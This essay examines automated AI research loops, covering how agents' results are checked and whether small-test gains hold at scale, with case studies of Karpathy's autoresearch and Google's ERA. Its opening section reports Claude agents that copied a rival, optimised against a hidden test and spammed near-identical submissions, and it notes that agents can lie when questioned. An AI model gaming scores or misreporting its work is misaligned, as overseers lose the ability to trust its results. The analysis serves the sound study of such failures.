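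Checking how an agent got its result can be slow even when there is a score. The research organisation Arcadia Impact had teams of four to six Claude agents work for about 16 hours at a time, and each run produced a couple of hundred submissions. In one run, the agents had to teach a model sets of invented concepts. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The researchers then copied the agents' conversations at various points and asked each copy what it was trying to do. One agent had dropped its own work to copy a rival, another was optimising directly against the hidden test, and a third had submitted more than ten nearly identical entries in the hope of a lucky score.

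The researchers also made the opposite mistake of rejecting useful work. In another project, agents were supposed to gather evidence for a blog post, but they mostly resubmitted the same text to a model judge whose scores varied by chance. The researcher dismissed a repeat of this run as worthless, but the same kind of questioning showed that the agents had spent part of it collecting useful data.

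In the best of the three projects, the score reached its maximum almost immediately, so the agents wrote harder tests of their own and made real progress on them. They did much the same when the team repeated the run. This is an encouraging example of models choosing the score, but people still had to check that the new tests made sense. As the run went on, the agents' descriptions of their work became very hard to understand.

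Asking agents about their aims is quick, and in these runs it revealed things the score did not show. The answers are weak evidence on their own, because an agent can lie and the wording of the question can influence what it says. Comparing the answers with what the agent submitted is a better check.

Even fairly quick checking can take up most of a project's time. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of Kirgis and colleagues' team, makes this point with Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a job that don't speed up limit the gain from speeding up the rest. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 10 of them for selection and checking. If agents do the other 90 days' work a hundred times faster, the whole project takes 10.9 days, which is about nine times faster. People then spend 92 per cent of the project's time selecting and checking.

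### Taste or variety?

Researchers often use the word *taste* for the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing before testing them. Wen and colleagues doubt that automated research needs it. They argue that if taste only means choosing directions that succeed, trying a wide variety of directions might work just as well. In their early trials, many ideas that sounded principled did not work. Human taste can also be wrong. Reviewers in the study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang overrated ideas that nobody had carried out yet.

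Whether variety is enough depends on how accurate the tests are and how much compute they take. Suppose one idea in five from a researcher with good taste is a real advance, compared with one in fifty from a varied but unselective agent. Testing five of the researcher's ideas or fifty of the agent's gives one real advance on average, so the agent may be the better choice if tests take little compute. But the earlier test catches only 80 per cent of real advances and wrongly passes 5 per cent of other ideas. On average, 0.8 real advances and 0.2 false ones pass from the researcher's five ideas, so 80 per cent of what passes is real. From the agent's fifty, 0.8 real advances and 2.45 false ones pass, so only about 25 per cent is real.

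In this example, taste serves as a second test before anyone pays for an experiment. Variety can replace taste where the score is almost never wrong, as with a properly checked packing, or where a good independent test is affordable. Neither condition holds for questions like those of Bowkis and colleagues.

A wider variety of ideas also doesn't help an agent decide when to give up on one. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study began with ideas much like those of the original researchers, then dropped the most ambitious ones after a few weak experiments. They could have dropped the good ones the same way if they had started with fifty ideas instead of six.

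## Do results found in small tests hold up at scale?

Scaling up is often the most expensive decision in a discovery project, and people usually base it on small tests. No laboratory could afford to train a full-size language model for every idea its agents propose. A loop therefore tests each idea by training a small model for a few minutes, or by fitting a forecasting program to one data set, on the assumption that the best-scoring idea would also score best at full scale.

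Only the ranking of methods has to carry over from small tests to large ones, especially among the top methods, from which people choose. A method may get 60 per cent of answers right in a small model and 90 per cent in a large one, and the search still works if the other methods improve too but stay behind.

### When two methods change places

Suppose a search compares two training methods by their error rates. Each tenfold increase in model size cuts method A's error by 40 per cent and method B's by 50 per cent.

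| Parameters in the model | Error with A | Error with B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 20.0% | 25.0% | A |
| 100 million | 12.0% | 12.5% | A |
| 1 billion | 7.2% | 6.3% | B |
| 10 billion | 4.3% | 3.1% | B |

A search that used only the smallest model would discard B, and repeating the test would not change that, because A really is better at that size. The two methods perform equally well at about 167 million parameters. At 10 billion, B makes 28 per cent fewer mistakes than A.

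Testing at two small sizes gives some warning. A's error is 0.80 times B's at 10 million parameters and 0.96 times B's at 100 million, a 1.2-fold increase in the ratio. Another increase of the same proportion would bring the ratio to 1.15 at a billion parameters, putting B ahead. But a small mistake in measurement could change the forecast. If B's error at 100 million were measured as 13.5 per cent, one point too high, the same calculation would give a ratio of 0.99 and put A slightly ahead.

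### Many cheap tests, a few costly ones

Staged testing tries ideas at several model sizes, which spreads the risk that a result won't hold up at scale. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 ideas in a tiny model for $1 each, the best 50 in a medium one for $50 each, and the best five at full size for $10,000 each. The total is $53,500, compared with $10 million for testing every idea at full size.

This method saves resources but misses ideas that work only at scale. These look average or worse in the tiny model, so they almost never reach the best 50. Giving ten of the 50 places to ideas picked at random would barely help, since each of the 960 ideas outside the top 40 would have about a 1 per cent chance of a second test. It would be better to let people reserve a few places for ideas that they have a specific reason to think need a large model.

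Laboratories also have to choose between running more tests and running longer ones. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of splitting 20 hours of GPU time to find the smallest language model that met a loose quality limit. Training 60 candidates for 20 minutes each produced the smallest model. Fewer, longer runs produced models that predicted text better but were larger.

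Some systems save time within a single test. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes an agent that stops unpromising training runs early, which made its search up to 2.4 times as efficient. Stopping early can also eliminate methods that start slowly but finish well. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) uses a model to predict an experiment's outcome instead of running it. The predictions are biased and noisy, but using them made training research agents three to four times faster. An occasional wrong prediction probably matters less in training than in choosing a final result.

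### Karpathy's five-minute experiments

The best-known example of transfer from a small model to a larger one is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released in March 2026. A coding agent edits the program that trains a small language model on one graphics processor, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit only if the score improves (Karpathy, 2026). The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen, so lower is better. The agent repeats this process and can run about a hundred experiments overnight.

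The agent kept 15 of the 83 experiments shown in the project's progress chart, which Garry's List reproduces. Fortune (2026) reports that in a longer, two-day run the agent tried 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger, though still fairly small, model, and it trained 11 per cent faster. The newsletter *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that the small model had 12 layers and the larger one 24, and that the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

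Several of the improvements corrected oversights in code that Karpathy had thought was well tuned. The agent found that a missing multiplier had left the model's attention too diffuse, and that one group of weights had no regularisation, the usual penalty on large weights. Oversights like these probably hurt a 24-layer model as well as a 12-layer one, which may be why the corrections carried over. The 11 per cent is for all 20 changes together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

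In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a related public project, and the time fell to 1.65 hours. This time the agent improved the network's design as well as its settings.

Independent repeats have mostly tested the five-minute loop, not the move to a larger model. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes a session on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, that improved the score by 2.82 per cent in 10.5 hours. The biggest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates. But some gains did not recur in the next session. One came from a short warm-up at the start of training, which the agent had kept in the 83-experiment run. Another came from a particular random seed and can only have been luck.

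The New Guard ran 127 experiments on a laptop and found that every sophisticated technique made the model worse and that only making it faster helped. On the H100, by contrast, the agent improved the model by making the network deeper. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) points out that with a fixed training time, a program can improve only by processing more text or by learning more from it. A slower chip processes much less text in five minutes, so a technique that takes extra time has less chance to make up for it. The two searches differed in other ways, but switching computers can probably change how methods rank, much as changing the model size can.

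### From ten minutes to an hour

Chen, Ge and colleagues extended Karpathy's set-up into a broader test. They gave agents nine goals, such as using the fewest parameters or the least training time, and required every model to stay above a minimum quality. Each candidate trained for at most ten minutes. The researchers then trained six of the winning programs, unchanged, for an hour each.

By the end of the hour, all six programs were behind the standard program they had started from. The four that agents had found while trying to save time or text kept their lead until between 42 and 51 minutes. One of them was as good after 30 minutes as the standard program was after almost 48, but at 60 minutes it scored 0.9478 bits per byte and the standard program scored 0.9295 (lower is better). Anyone who had stopped the comparison at 30 minutes, three times the length of the original tests, would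 have chosen the wrong program for an hour's training.

Chen, Ge and colleagues blame the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step. Training programs usually lower it towards the end. One winning program had cut it to zero after about 24 minutes, and another had cut it to 2 per cent of its starting value after about 27 minutes, so their models learned little afterwards. The fault lies in one setting, and stretching the learning-rate schedule to fit the longer run might have kept much of the advantage.

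The underlying ideas did better than the finished programs. The researchers collected the discoveries from all nine goals and let an agent select, adapt and combine them in a new search, with an hour of training per candidate. The resulting program reached 0.9112 bits per byte with a model of the same size. It also had a lower training loss than the standard program, both after the same amount of text and after the same amount of computation. However, the researchers did not compare it with the result of a similar search without the collection, so the extra searching may explain part of the gain.

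The ranking of the search systems also depended on which model they used. AutoScientists, in which several agents coordinate their work, came first of six with Claude Opus 5 but fifth with GPT-6 Astra. GEAR, an evolutionary system, rose from fourth with Opus 5 to first with GPT-6 Astra. The reversal probably happened partly because AutoScientists ran about 85 experiments per goal with Opus 5 and only 30 with GPT-6 Astra.

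### Google's system for scientific software

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) searches for programs that score well on a scientific task, such as forecasting hospital admissions. The preprint *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) first described ERA, and *Nature* published the paper on 19 May 2026.

ERA stores every program in a tree and uses a version of PUCT, the rule TTT-Discover also uses, to choose which program to rewrite next. This version uses each program's rank instead of its raw score, which makes it easier to keep the same settings across tasks. The score usually levels off after 300 to 1,000 programs. The researchers tuned the search on 16 beginner-friendly contests from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and then applied it to six scientific problems. Both the search procedure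 and the programs it found therefore had to transfer.

People and other AI tools supplied many of the ideas. One task was to combine different laboratories' measurements of gene activity in single cells, removing differences caused by equipment while keeping biological ones. The researchers put summaries of published methods into ERA's prompt, then had it combine the methods in pairs. They also tried ideas from Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web, and from Google's AI co-scientist. ERA searched with one data set, and the researchers tested the best-scoring methods on six others from a public leaderboard, with about 1.7 million cells in total.

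| Source of the idea | Programs tested | Better than every published method on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods, and one search without advice | 11 | 6 |
| Pairs of those 11 | 55 | 29 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 9 | 4 |
| AI co-scientist | 12 | 1 |

ERA's best program scored 14 per cent higher than the best published method on six data sets that the search had not used, which is good evidence of transfer to new data. The researchers had asked ERA to implement one published method, and on attempt 429 it added a step from another. They confirmed by hand that this step was essential and that it also improved the original method.

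The benefit of ERA's tree search varied with the model. Aygün and colleagues compared 128 ERA programs with the best of 1,000 independent samples, using five models on two tasks. ERA did better in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was GPT-5 on the cell task, where independent samples did slightly better. On flu forecasting, ERA reduced the error by 21 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro but by only 0.6 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is within the usual variation between runs. These scores come from the data that guided the search, so they are useful for comparing the search methods but don't show how well the programs would do on new data.

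### Forecasting a season that had not happened yet

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly forecasts of hospital admissions from dozens of expert teams and combines them into an *ensemble*, which has usually been more accurate than any single team. Aygün and colleagues made retrospective forecasts for the 2024–25 COVID-19 season, choosing a model for each period using data from the six weeks before it. ERA's average error was 26 and the CDC ensemble's was 29, on a score that penalises both inaccuracy and misplaced confidence.

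They also tested many separate strategies, and 14 beat the ensemble. Ten of those combined two existing models. But the comparison covered only three weeks, and one of the paper's reviewers warned that a model can do well for a while by predicting low, steady numbers when there is little COVID-19.

In a much more demanding live test the following season, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) forecast admissions for flu, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) before the outcomes were known. They report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that an ensemble of ERA's models consistently matched or beat the CDC ensembles, even for RSV, which had little past data. According to Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, Google's forecasts had the best average accuracy over the season for all three viruses.

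This is the strongest evidence of transfer for ERA, because the search could not have fitted its programs to numbers that did not exist yet. But it applies to the ensemble, and some individual programs may have done much worse. In tests on past data, Martinson and colleagues also found that the choice of score mattered and that measuring errors on a logarithmic scale prevented reward hacking.

### What the reviewers doubted

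In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper, one reviewer objected that five of the six tasks are about prediction, so they show skill at engineering more than at scientific discovery. The researchers replied that ERA had since found an exact formula in theoretical astrophysics and worked out the mechanism of a simulated neural circuit. The final paper still clearly distinguishes improving predictive models from "genuine scientific discovery".

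Another reviewer questioned the cell benchmark. Its cell-type labels come partly from other models' output, and a program that makes data from different patients look alike may be removing real biological differences. All six test data sets could share these problems. ERA's programs transferred to new data, but higher scores there don't necessarily mean that they capture the biology more accurately.

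The time-series results were the most disputed. ERA had beaten a public leaderboard as it stood on 18 May 2025, but stronger entries had appeared by the time of the review. For one version, ERA built a single forecasting program by maximising its average score over the whole benchmark. The program contains a list of six countries whose holidays it takes into account. That list may suit the benchmark's data, but it is a reason to test the program on other data before relying on it. The reviewer who objected that the leaderboard was outdated still recommended rejection after the revision, partly because the abstract called the results state of the art, a description that no longer appears in the published abstract.

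Reviewers also complained that they could not reproduce the results. Google released a general version of the tree search, but one reviewer found that it lacked the prompts, the scoring programs and the settings for each task. Other reviewers were satisfied, and one called the paper "a convincing study" of what language models and search can do together.

Google has since used ERA on other problems, which partly addresses the doubts about generality. ERA's programs estimate carbon dioxide in the air every ten minutes from weather-satellite data and forecast US retail sales at least as well as a commercial consensus estimate. Dorfman and Brenner count eight manuscripts that apply the system to specific problems, but they don't report how many attempts failed.

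### Why some gains carry over

Dependence on one data set is the easiest of these problems to check for. ERA's cell programs and the jailbreak methods from Anthropic's August study were each found by searching on a single test, but the cell programs held up on other data and the jailbreak methods mostly did not hold up on other benchmarks. The new cell data involved the same task and measures, and many of the programs built on methods that scientists had already used on varied data. A different jailbreak benchmark may use a different kind of trick, so a defence fitted to one can fail against the other.

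A gain can also depend on what a particular model already knows. Anthropic's label-correcting method needed a strong model with clear preferences of its own, and it gave no measurable benefit with Claude Sonnet 4. Autoresearch trains each model from scratch, so its improvements did not rely on existing knowledge. When a method does rely on it, researchers need to check whether the new model has the ability the method uses, not just whether it is larger.

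Short training runs favour programs that learn quickly and then stop improving, as the one-hour test showed. The remedy is to separate the idea from the settings that suit a short run, retune those settings, and test again at two or more run lengths. A lead that grows as the tests get larger is a good sign. For example, FunSearch's bin-packing rule had a larger advantage over best fit on large problems than on the small ones used to find it.

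It also matters how closely the test resembles the intended use. AlphaEvolve's rule for Google's data centres was tested under conditions close to its intended use, because the simulator used records from the same data centres. Research on small language models may be much further from its intended use. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, examined a public contest to train a model of 124 million parameters as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR expects that what matters at this size is very different from what matters above 100 billion parameters, a scale about 800 times larger.

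The increases in scale tested so far are much smaller. Karpathy doubled the number of layers, Anthropic's August methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the programs that fell behind had trained for six times as long as in the search. A 31-fold speed-up could shrink a great deal in a very large model and still be valuable, but an 11 per cent gain could easily disappear or become a loss.
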